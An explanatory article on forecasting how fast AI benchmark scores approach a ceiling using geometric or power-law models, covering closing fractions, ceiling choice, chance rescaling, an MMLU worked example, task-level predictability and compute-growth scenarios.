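# Extrapolating the gap between AI and human performance with geometric models, and how the choice of metric changes the answer

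## What does it mean to say that scaling closes a fixed fraction of the gap?

A geometric model of AI progress extrapolates test scores by assuming that each equal step of scale, usually a tenfold increase in training computation, closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a system's score and a ceiling. If one step takes a system halfway to the ceiling, the next takes it half of the remaining way. The model is called geometric because the successive gaps form a geometric sequence. Researchers more often describe the same curve as a power law with a ceiling, or with an irreducible error.

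Forecasters use these curves to estimate how much more scale AI systems would need to match people at a task. Drawing one requires only two measurements and an assumed ceiling, so the method is attractive but also easy to misuse.

### Scores, ceilings and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, most often by the percentage of correct answers. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, for example 25 percent on a test with four options per question. Weak systems score near chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that most models trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations struggled to beat guessing. Some scored below chance because they failed to interpret the question format.

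Human level is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The ceiling is the score that a fitted curve approaches but never passes. The two can differ, and on many tests they must. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match and sometimes exceed experts on a wide range of benchmarks, which could not happen if the experts' score were the ceiling. Below, "the gap" means the distance to the ceiling unless the text names human level.

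Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Better algorithms and data let a developer get the same performance from fewer operations. Forecasters therefore also count effective compute, which Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, following Epoch AI, defines as the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without any innovation.

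Loss is another kind of score, for which lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and loss is its average penalty on the tokens that actually follow. The penalty is one bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it one quarter. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) describes loss first falling from 8 bits per character for random guessing to around 5 for a model that has learnt only how often letters and spaces occur. Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could know every next word of a text in advance. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) therefore split it into an irreducible part, which is the floor for any model, and a reducible part above that. The floor corresponds to the ceiling on a score where higher is better, and the reducible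 loss is the gap.

Researchers measure scale in multiples partly because training compute varies too widely to show clearly on an ordinary axis. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. On an ordinary axis running from zero to Grok 4, GPT-3 would sit 0.06 percent of the way along, indistinguishable from zero. Grok 4 took roughly 1,600 times as many operations, which is 3.2 tenfold steps. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so one tenfold step has taken about seventeen months.

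The better reason is empirical. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data and training time were not the bottleneck, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. That is a 5 percent reduction whether the doubling adds a thousand parameters or half a billion. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would reduce the loss by about 40 percent.

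### The formula

Write $G(0)$ for the gap today and $f$ for the closing fraction, the share of the remaining gap that one step of scale removes. Each step leaves the share $1-f$, so after $n$ steps

$$G(n) = G(0)\,(1-f)^n.$$

If a benchmark has a ceiling of 90 percent and a system scores 50, the gap is 40 points. With $f = 1/2$, each tenfold increase in operations halves the gap, so four increases leave gaps of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and the score rises to 70, 80, 85 and 87.5. The fourth increase adds 2.5 points, compared with 20 for the first, and takes a thousand times as many additional operations.

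$n$ need not be a whole number. The *International AI Safety Report* cites forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, which is 2.1 steps and would cut the 40-point gap to a little over 9. We can also solve the formula for $n$. Getting from 40 points to 1 takes $\log(1/40)/\log(1/2)$, or 5.3 steps, which is about a 200,000-fold increase in compute.

Chance level needs some care here, though less than one might expect. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, rescale multiple-choice accuracy $Q$ so that guessing counts as zero:

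$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

On a test with four options per question, rescaling scores so that chance is zero turns a raw score of 70 percent into 60. The gap to a perfect score grows from 30 points to 40, but every gap on the test grows by the same ratio, so the fraction of the gap that scaling closes doesn't change. Rescaling matters when averaging benchmarks with different chance levels, or when fitting a curve that has to start at zero.

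### Why this is a power law

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The geometric model becomes one as soon as the steps are multiples. If training starts from compute $C_0$ and rises to $C$, the number of tenfold steps is $n = \log_{10}(C/C_0)$. Putting that into the formula gives

$$G(C) = G(C_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-a}, \qquad f = 1 - 10^{-a}.$$

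With an exponent $a$ of 0.1, each tenfold increase in scale closes 21 percent of the gap. An exponent of 0.3 closes 50 percent, and an exponent of 1 closes 90 percent. The score is the ceiling minus the remaining gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, writes the standard scaling law for loss as $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the floor. This is the same equation except for the sign, because the gap is added to a floor instead of subtracted from a ceiling.

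Finnveden (2020) noted the equivalence in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, while projecting the results of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. If scores plotted against the logarithm of scale approach their limit like a decaying exponential, then the logarithm of the remaining error falls linearly with the logarithm of scale, which means the error follows a power law. Finnveden added that the argument carries over between loss, model size, data and compute, because power laws connect these quantities and their logarithms are therefore linearly related.

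Measuring progress in tenfold steps is a convention. A gap that halves with each tenfold increase in compute shrinks by 19 percent with each doubling, and both numbers describe the same curve. Some researchers instead report the multiple of compute that halves the error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 90-fold, using the exponent from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how best to divide compute between model size and data. This is equivalent to a closing fraction of about 30 percent per tenfold step.

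Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* points out that scaling laws predict loss, and that getting from loss to a test score takes a further model. A power law in loss therefore doesn't guarantee one in benchmark performance. Fogelson and colleagues sketch a model in which a question requires $T$ tokens in a row to be right, the reducible loss per token is $L$, and the tokens are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then $e^{-LT}$, and when errors are rare the error rate is close to $LT$. With a loss of 0.001 and answers 100 tokens long, the error rate is 9.5 percent, and halving the loss lowers it to 4.9 percent. So near a perfect score, the benchmark's error rate approximately follows the power law of the loss. The independence assumption is strong, since a wrong turn early in a proof tends to spoil what comes after, and the approximation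 fails for systems that still get most questions wrong.

Krajewski and colleagues fit a power law directly to the negative logarithm of accuracy, without first predicting loss. At 90 percent accuracy the negative logarithm is 0.105, almost the same as the error rate of 0.1, so their curve and the geometric model coincide near a perfect score. At 50 percent accuracy it is 0.69, while the error rate is 0.5. They chose the logarithm because a plain power law in accuracy can only flatten as compute grows, whereas accuracy on some of their benchmarks followed an S-shape, bending upward first. The geometric model therefore describes at best the upper part of the curve, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats even the scaling law for loss as a local empirical model, with slopes that vary between regimes.

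### Equal multiples against equal additions

"A fixed fraction per step" can also mean something much more optimistic. Suppose that each equal *addition* of compute closed the same fraction of the gap. Compute would then act on the gap as time acts on a radioactive sample, and the gap would decay exponentially in compute itself:

$$G(C) = G(C_0)\,e^{-k(C-C_0)}.$$

The constant $k$ determines how fast the gap closes. Both rules can fit the same early data. For example, a system trained with one unit of compute might have a gap of 40 points, and a system trained with ten units a gap of 20. One forecaster could conclude that each tenfold increase in compute halves the gap, and another that every nine extra units halve it.

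| Gap to the ceiling (points) | Compute needed if each tenfold increase halves the gap | Compute needed if each nine added units halve the gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 37 |

At 100 units, the multiplicative rule leaves a gap of 10 points, while the additive rule leaves 0.02. A developer who believed the additive rule would expect to reduce the gap to 2.5 points with less than four times the present budget, but under the multiplicative rule this would take a thousand times the present budget.

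The scaling studies strongly favour the multiplicative rule. Under the additive rule, adding a million parameters would close the same fraction of the remaining gap for a model with a billion parameters as for a model with a million. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the addition doubles the small model's size and closes 5 percent of its gap, but it closes almost none of the large model's gap.

Plots against calendar time can hide the distinction. Fogelson and colleagues show that a power law in compute becomes exponential decay in time when compute grows exponentially. If compute grows fivefold a year and the gap halves with each tenfold increase, the gap shrinks by about 38 percent a year. A chart of scores by release date, which leaves out compute, would seem to show a fixed fraction of the gap closing each year. This pattern would last only as long as compute kept growing exponentially.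 If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, the fraction closed each year would fall, even though the relation between compute and score had not changed.

### Three choices behind every forecast

Anyone who extrapolates in this way has to choose a scale axis, a score and a ceiling, and the forecast depends on all three.

The fraction also depends on whether scale is measured in raw or effective compute. Suppose again that the gap has halved with each tenfold increase in raw compute, while raw compute grew fivefold a year. If algorithms also became two to six times more efficient each year, the range used in the *International AI Safety Report*'s projections, then effective compute grew ten- to thirtyfold a year, and each tenfold increase in it closed only 28 to 38 percent of the gap. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who applies the 50 percent to future effective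 compute counts the algorithmic progress twice.

The same results can look bounded or unbounded depending on the metric. Percent correct stops at 100. Fogelson and colleagues also consider the logarithm of one over the error rate, which is in effect the number of nines in the reliability (three for 99.9 percent). If the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in scale, this number rises by 0.3 each time, without limit. They warn that the choice of metric alone can determine whether performance appears to converge or diverge.

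Forecasters often have to guess the ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues set it at 100 percent by default, and lower in a variant for benchmarks with mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Finnveden put it about 5 percent above human performance where a human score existed. For machine translation, which lacked good data, Finnveden set it "somewhat arbitrarily" at 55 on the usual scale. Henighan and colleagues could estimate the lowest achievable loss for images and video, but not for language.

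The forecast depends heavily on the guessed ceiling. Suppose a system scored 50 percent and, one step later, 70. If the ceiling is 90, the gap fell from 40 to 20, so $f$ is 0.5 and the next three scores are 80, 85 and 87.5. If the ceiling is 100, the gap fell from 50 to 30, so $f$ is only 0.4, but the next three scores are higher, at 82, 89.2 and 93.5. If people score 92 on this test, a ceiling of 100 implies that AI will overtake them within three more steps, while a ceiling of 90 implies that it never will.

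## How is the closing fraction measured, and is it constant?

To measure $f$, a forecaster needs scores from models that differ in training compute and, ideally, in nothing else. The forecaster picks a ceiling, subtracts each score from it to get the gap, and plots the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of compute. On those axes a power law is a straight line:

$$\log_{10} G = \text{constant} - a\,\log_{10} C.$$

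The steepness of the line is the exponent $a$, and $f = 1-10^{-a}$ as before. With only two models there is no need to draw anything. If their gaps are $G_1$ and $G_2$, and $n$ tenfold steps of compute lie between them, then

$$f = 1-\left(\frac{G_2}{G_1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For example, suppose a gap falls from 40 points to 25 over a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold steps. The two steps together leave 62.5 percent of the gap, so each leaves 79 percent and $f$ is 21 percent.

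Any two points lie on a line, so testing whether $f$ is constant takes at least three models. It also requires checking the residuals, the distances between the points and the fitted line. Residuals that scatter at random suggest noise. If the points at both ends lie below the line and those in the middle lie above it, the gap is shrinking faster at the end than at the start, and $f$ is rising.

Assuming the wrong ceiling can also make a constant closing fraction look as if it is changing. Suppose a system scores 50, 70, 80 and 85 over successive tenfold steps. If the true ceiling is 90, the gap halves at each step. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 gets gaps of 50, 30, 20 and 15, finds that the steps closed 40, 33 and 25 percent of the gap, and concludes that progress is slowing. With an assumed ceiling of 86, the steps closed 56, 63 and 83 percent, and progress seems to be speeding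 up.

Forecasters who can't justify a ceiling can estimate it as a parameter of the fit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes doing this for loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $c$ is the floor, to models trained with the same methodology and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

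The extra constant changes what $f$ measures, however, so a closing fraction means little unless the forecaster says whether it applies to the whole loss or only to the part above the constant. In *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, Alyssa Vance (2022) compared the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, with the one from the Chinchilla study, which has a large floor and a larger exponent. In Vance's version of the first law, loss falls by 11 percent per tenfold step, while with the Chinchilla study's exponents, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 30 percent. The two laws behave similarly over a certain range of compute and very differently beyond it.

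### Points near chance

Rescaling scores for chance level leaves $f$ unchanged, but models near chance can still spoil the fit. A model that only guesses has a gap of 75 points to a perfect score, however little compute went into it. The geometric curve has no such limit, so for small enough models it rises past 75 and predicts scores worse than guessing.

MMLU, for example, is a knowledge test with 14,079 four-option multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and reports scores for four sizes of GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0 percent, about the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9 percent.

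*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of all four models, so we can compute $f$. It is practically zero between the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, and 22 percent between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest. A line fitted to all four points gives about 16 percent, which matches neither interval, and predicts that the smallest model gets 22 percent correct, which is below chance. The residuals show the bend described above, with both ends below the line and the middle above it.

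The obvious remedy is to exclude models that can't yet do the task, though this leaves fewer data points. OpenAI did something similar when predicting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, because very low success rates are hard or impossible to estimate.

### A worked example: MMLU in 2023

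In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (July 2022), Jacob Steinhardt reported that the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was for the best MMLU score to rise from 67.5 percent to 93 percent by mid-2025. In 2023 a reader commented that 93 percent felt high, but after testing it with a geometric extrapolation decided that "it totally checks".

The commenter set the ceiling at 100 percent and used three data points. RoBERTa, an early language model, had a gap of 72.1 points at 1.32 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 30 at 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and GPT-4 had a gap of 13.6 at about 1.74 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The two-point formula gives an $f$ of 31 percent between the first two models and 36 percent between the last two. Reaching 93.1 percent, a gap of 6.9, would then take between 31 and 69 times GPT-4's compute, depending on which pair is used. The commenter estimated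 41 times, considered 20 or 80 possible, and ruled out 500.

The middle point combines GPT-3's training compute with GPT-3.5's score, which weakens the apparent support for a constant fraction from an $f$ of 31 percent followed by 36. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is the training compute of GPT-3, which scored 43.9 percent. The score of 70.0 belongs to GPT-3.5. The same paper puts the base version of RoBERTa at 1.50 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which slightly corrects the figure used here. The table shows the results with GPT-3's own score and the corrected figure for RoBERTa.

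| Points that set the slope | $f$, commenter's figures | Multiple of GPT-4's compute for 93.1% | $f$, corrected figures | Multiple of GPT-4's compute for 93.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First and second | 31% | 69 | 10% | 1.9 million |
| First and third | 33% | 47 | 34% | 45 |
| Second and third | 36% | 31 | 56% | 7 |

The fraction looked nearly constant because of the mismatch. With GPT-3's own score as the middle point, the gap closes slowly at first and then quickly, and estimates of the required compute range from 7 times to 1.9 million times GPT-4's. The estimate from the two end points barely changes because it ignores the middle point. Keeping GPT-3.5 and correcting its compute instead probably wouldn't keep the fraction nearly constant either, because GPT-3.5 likely used more compute than GPT-3. The correction would move its point to the right, which lowers the first fraction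 and raises the second.

The first point is also unreliable, because RoBERTa's 27.9 percent is only 2.9 points above guessing, which makes its place on the compute axis nearly arbitrary. If the commenter had started from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took about 17 times as much compute and scored slightly lower, the first fraction would have been 55 percent instead of 31. The models also differ in more than compute. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained it further) on question-answering data, but gave GPT-3 only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning matters a good deal on MMLU. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9 percent and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

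The third point depends on a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The commenter estimated it from a leaked parameter count and the hardware OpenAI was thought to have. If the true figure were half the estimate, the commenter's last two points would imply a need for 17 times GPT-4's compute. If it were double, they would imply a need for 57 times GPT-4's compute, a budget 13 times as large in absolute terms.

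The commenter's three points are consistent with a constant fraction $f$ only if the ceiling is 110 percent. With any ceiling that a model could reach, $f$ rises, and it rises faster with a lower ceiling, such as a human score.

The 93 percent figure did well as a forecast of the date. The model o3 scores 92.9 percent on MMLU, and 93.3 percent at its highest effort setting, in the results table of OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code that the company stopped updating for new models in July 2025. This result is a much weaker test of the compute estimate, because the table gives no training compute. The prompts also differ: GPT-4 was given five example questions before each answer, while OpenAI's newer tests mostly give no examples and ask the model to reason step by step. Part of the gap may have closed because of changes that a plot against training compute leaves out.

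### Does a fast-improving task keep improving fast?

MMLU's overall score is an average of 57 subjects. If each subject had its own constant $f$, a forecaster could use small models to sort the subjects into fast and slow ones and expect the order to last. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) looked for a similar pattern by testing whether each task's gain in percentage points from one model to the next predicted its gain at the following model.

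She found that it didn't, using published results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. On Gopher, a task's gain from a small version to the 7-billion-parameter one did not help predict its gain from there to the full 280 billion. This held on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks. Gains up to Gopher did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For PaLM on BIG-bench, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for 4 percent of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion ($R^2 = 0.04$). The result was similar on thirty other language-understanding tasks.

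The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher can't be used to estimate $f$, because the two models used almost the same training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.46 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Chinchilla. DeepMind made Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on about four times as much text. Its 2022 paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reports an MMLU average of 67.6 percent for Chinchilla, 7.6 points above Gopher. So 19 percent of the gap to a perfect score closed with 3 percent more compute.

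Percentage points are also a poor unit for testing a geometric model. Consider three imaginary tasks that all start at 40 percent, with a ceiling of 100 and closing fractions of 20, 50 and 80 percent. Over two steps, the first gains 12 points and then 9.6, the second 30 and then 15, and the third 48 and then 9.6. Each task follows the model perfectly, yet the correlation between first and second gains is zero, because the fastest task has only 12 points left to gain after the first step.

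Several commenters pointed out that percentages compress differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and suggested using the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$, which stretches both ends. Vance reran the Gopher data using logits and still found no correlation. This result is more serious than the first because logits would restore a nearly perfect correlation for the three imaginary tasks.

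The logarithm of the error would give an even more direct test, because under the geometric model it should fall by the same amount at each step. One commenter tried this on Gopher and found a tighter relationship, mainly among the smaller models. But Vance's plot for the smaller models, which used gains from 1 to 7 billion parameters, showed a negative correlation. Tasks that had just improved more tended to improve less the next time, which is the opposite of what a stable closing fraction would produce.

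### Was it just noise?

Most of the remaining objections concern noise. Some MMLU subjects have as few as 100 questions, so a model with a true ability of 60 percent will often score 55 or 65 by luck. Gwern added that retraining the same model from a different random start would also change its scores, and that a comparison of two models is a sample of one, no matter how many tasks they attempt. The smaller Gopher models were near chance on MMLU, so a subject's gain from one model to the next was mostly luck.

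Vance replied that noise would not produce a zero. It would produce a negative correlation, because a task on which the middle model got lucky shows a large gain before and a small gain after. She simulated 60 tasks with different amounts of noise to demonstrate this. The argument can also be written down. Suppose each task has a true gain that is the same at both steps and varies across tasks with variance $V$, while every score carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The middle model's noise adds to the first gain and subtracts from the second, so the correlation is

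$$r = \frac{V-\sigma^2}{V+2\sigma^2}.$$

$r$ is −0.5 if there are no real differences between tasks, and 1 if there is no noise. It is zero only if the real variation equals the noise, and Vance thought the two were unlikely to cancel exactly every time.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and I give it less weight than she did, for two reasons you can see in the formula.

The cancellation only has to be approximate, because $R^2$ stays at or below 0.04 whenever $V$ is between 0.5 and 1.75 times $\sigma^2$. With 60 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the usual significance level.

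The formula also assumes that the two steps are similar, but Gopher's were not. If the smaller models are guessing, the first gain is only noise, while the second includes large real differences between subjects. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points and the real second gains have a standard deviation of 14, the expected correlation is −0.19 instead of −0.5. One commenter similarly argued that the jump from 7 to 280 billion parameters was so large that it would outweigh any reversion to the mean.

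Another explanation requires hardly any noise. Each task might stay near chance, improve rapidly over a short range of scale, and then level off, with the timing different for every task. When model sizes are spaced far apart, the same task will seldom improve twice in a row, so the first gain is a poor predictor of the second. The commenter who worked through the cases concluded that the correlation should be around zero or very slightly positive. Testing models closer together in size would help distinguish this explanation from noise.

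There is also reason to expect erratic scores on single multiple-choice tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting these scores to the probability a model places on the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong if its confidence in one wrong answer grows faster.

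### From single tasks to averages

Vance's results are good evidence against forecasting a single task from its last improvement, at least with two or three widely spaced models. They provide very little evidence about averages, because a correlation is unaffected by any gain that all tasks share. If every MMLU subject truly gained 10 points at each step, the average would be easy to forecast, since sampling error on 14,079 questions is only about 0.4 points. Noise in the individual subject scores would still produce a correlation of −0.5 in Vance's test.

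The published results fit this picture. Chinchilla's average MMLU score was 7.6 points higher than Gopher's, but it did worse on four subjects and the same on two. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may occasionally worsen with scale, but the average logarithm of the success rate across a group of problems approximately followed a power law. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered predictions for GPT-4 from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good for most groups, with the main exception being the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Owen's back-tests for Epoch AI, discussed later, compare averages and single tasks more systematically.

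Averaging can make the closing fraction change over time, though, even when every task is perfectly geometric. Take a benchmark made of two equally weighted tasks, each with a gap of 60 points, one with a closing fraction of 80 percent and the other with 20. The average gap goes from 60 to 30, then to 20.4 and 15.6. The first step closes half of it, the second 32 percent and the third 24. The fast task is soon almost finished, so most of the remaining gap comes from the slow one. Tasks that are still at chance have the opposite effect, since each one that starts to improve speeds up the average. A benchmark's closing fraction can therefore rise or fall as its mix of unfinished tasks changes, and a forecaster who fits one line to the average assumes that the mix will stay roughly the same.

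## Does the gap ever close?

Strictly, the gap never closes in a geometric model, because it stays above zero after any finite number of steps. But someone who asks whether it will close may only want to know when it will be too small to matter, or when AI will outscore people, and the same curve can often give a date for either.

### Zero, a tolerance, or human level

The number of steps until the gap falls from $G(0)$ to some tolerance $e$ is

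$$n = \frac{\ln\left(e/G(0)\right)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

In the MMLU extrapolation above, GPT-4 was 13.6 points short of a perfect score, and the closing fraction was roughly one third. At that rate, the gap shrinks to one point after 6.4 tenfold steps, which would take about nine years at seventeen months a step. Shrinking it from one point to a tenth of a point would take another eight years, as would each further reduction by a factor of ten.

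The measured gap on a real test can reach zero even though the curve never does. A gap of 13.6 points on MMLU is about 1,900 wrong answers out of 14,079. After 18.6 steps, or 27 years at the same rate, the expected number of errors on the curve falls to one. If errors were independent, a system at that point would have a 37 percent chance of a perfect score.

Passing human level is a different matter, because it depends on where people score relative to the ceiling. Call the ceiling $K$, human level $H$ and the system's present score $S$. The system draws level with people when its gap to the ceiling has shrunk to $K-H$, which happens after

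$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{K-H}{K-S}\right)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

steps. If the ceiling is human level itself, $K-H$ is zero and no finite $n$ will do. The system comes within any tolerance of people but never catches them. If the ceiling lies below human level, the logarithm has no real value, and the system levels off short of people however much compute it gets.

The table shows when a system starting from GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU would reach an assumed human score of 90 under different ceilings, with $f$ fixed at one third.

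| Ceiling | Tenfold steps to reach 90 | Years at fivefold compute growth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 95 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 91 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 90.1 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| 90 or lower | never | never |

Refitting $f$ for each ceiling would shorten the longer waits somewhat, but the last row would stay the same. Lowering the ceiling from 95 to 90.1 adds almost eleven years to the wait, and scores in the mid-eighties provide very little evidence about which ceiling is right.

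Vance's *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares two laws fitted to real language-model losses, one from Kaplan and colleagues and the other known as the Chinchilla law. Her formulas for the two laws give nearly the same loss at 10<sup>20</sup> operations (2.64 for Kaplan and 2.61 for Chinchilla) and at 10<sup>22</sup> (2.10 and 2.14), but at 10<sup>30</sup> they give 0.83 and 1.72. The Kaplan law would reach a loss of 1.5 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while the Chinchilla law never reaches it because its floor is 1.69. Vance adds that Kaplan and colleagues expected their pure power law to fail eventually.

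*Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would be an unbelievably convenient coincidence if intelligence had a limit below or close to human level. That is a reasonable argument about intelligence, but it doesn't fix the ceiling $K$ for any particular test, where bad questions can limit everyone's score. A commenter on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* noticed that PaLM improved on one BIG-bench task between 8 and 62 billion parameters, then slipped slightly at 540 billion while still far below 100 percent. The commenter suspected that most of the questions had no answer that reasoning could find. If so, people would do badly on them too, and we couldn't infer from the plateau whether PaLM could pass human level.

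### From steps to dates

All the dates so far assume that compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The next table varies only the growth of compute, with the gap still at 13.6 points and the closing fraction at one third. In every row compute grows fivefold in the first year, and $t$ is the number of years from now.

| Growth of compute | Gap after 10 years | Years until the gap is 1 point |
|---|---:|---:|
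| Exponential: fivefold every year | 0.8 | 9 |
| Polynomial: proportional to $(1+t)^{2.32}$ | 5.1 | 590 |
| Linear: the same amount added every year | 7.1 | 680,000 |
| Fivefold a year, then no growth after three tenfold steps | 4.0 | never |

In the last row, compute stops growing after a little over four years, and a gap of about 4 points remains permanently. In the polynomial and linear rows, compute grows without bound, so the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. But the capped developer is ahead of both for the first ten years. The polynomial developer needs nearly 19 years to reach the same thousandfold increase in compute, and the linear one needs 250. Knowing that a gap closes in the limit is therefore of little use for planning the next decade.

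The record since 2020 favours the exponential row, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that such growth can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending, which they say it has so far.

There are still good reasons to expect a slowdown. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that investment and chip production can't keep expanding at recent rates, and that growth in training compute will slow within a few years unless AI has automated much of the economy's work first. He also expects growth in research staff to slow, because leading companies have been adding researchers too fast to continue into the 2030s.

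Training compute doesn't rise with every new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. A geometric curve based on raw training compute would therefore give GPT-5 the larger gap, although it is the stronger model. Such a forecast has to count steps in effective compute, because raw compute can fall while scores improve.

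Using effective compute raises the question of whether algorithms would go on improving if the growth of raw compute slowed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Their model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the multiplier that better algorithms apply to training compute, $E$ is the compute spent on experiments, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. A larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. While $E$ grows exponentially, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If developers halve the growth rates of both training and experimental compute, the growth rate of effective compute also halves, and every step takes twice as long.

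Whitfill and colleagues apply this to time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

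The evidence for this model is moderate. Under the model, multiplying training compute by a given amount always multiplies the horizon by the same factor if algorithms don't change. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share most of their training methods. They inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers don't regard the result as decisive.

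Their equation also makes the capped case in the table less severe. If $E$ stops growing, $A$ keeps growing as a power of time, with exponent $1/\beta$. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms now improve about 3.5-fold a year, which over ten years would come to 280,000-fold, or 5.4 tenfold steps. If experimental compute stayed flat and $\beta$ were 1 (a value chosen only for illustration), the improvement over ten years would be 13.5-fold, or 1.1 steps. So if raw compute were capped, the gap would still shrink, but at the slow pace shown in the polynomial row.

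Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that AI systems will not take over the research and speed it up without more compute, so the equation leaves out this possibility.

### When each step takes less time than the last

Suppose instead that progress accelerates, so that each tenfold step takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first step takes time $T$, then all the steps together take

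$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10T.$$

If each step takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many steps take only ten times as long as the first. With a first step of seventeen months, the gap closes completely after 14.3 years, whereas it never closes if every step takes the same time. The two forecasts are similar for a long time before the gap closes. The gap of 13.6 points falls to one point after seven years if the steps shorten and after nine if they don't.

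The end of this series is implausible, because by year 14 a developer would need about 10<sup>36</sup> times the present effective compute. The curve can at best describe a limited period of accelerating progress, so a forecaster who uses it needs some idea of when that period ends.

Even infinitely many shrinking steps raise the score only to the ceiling $K$, so if $K$ is below human level, the system never passes people.

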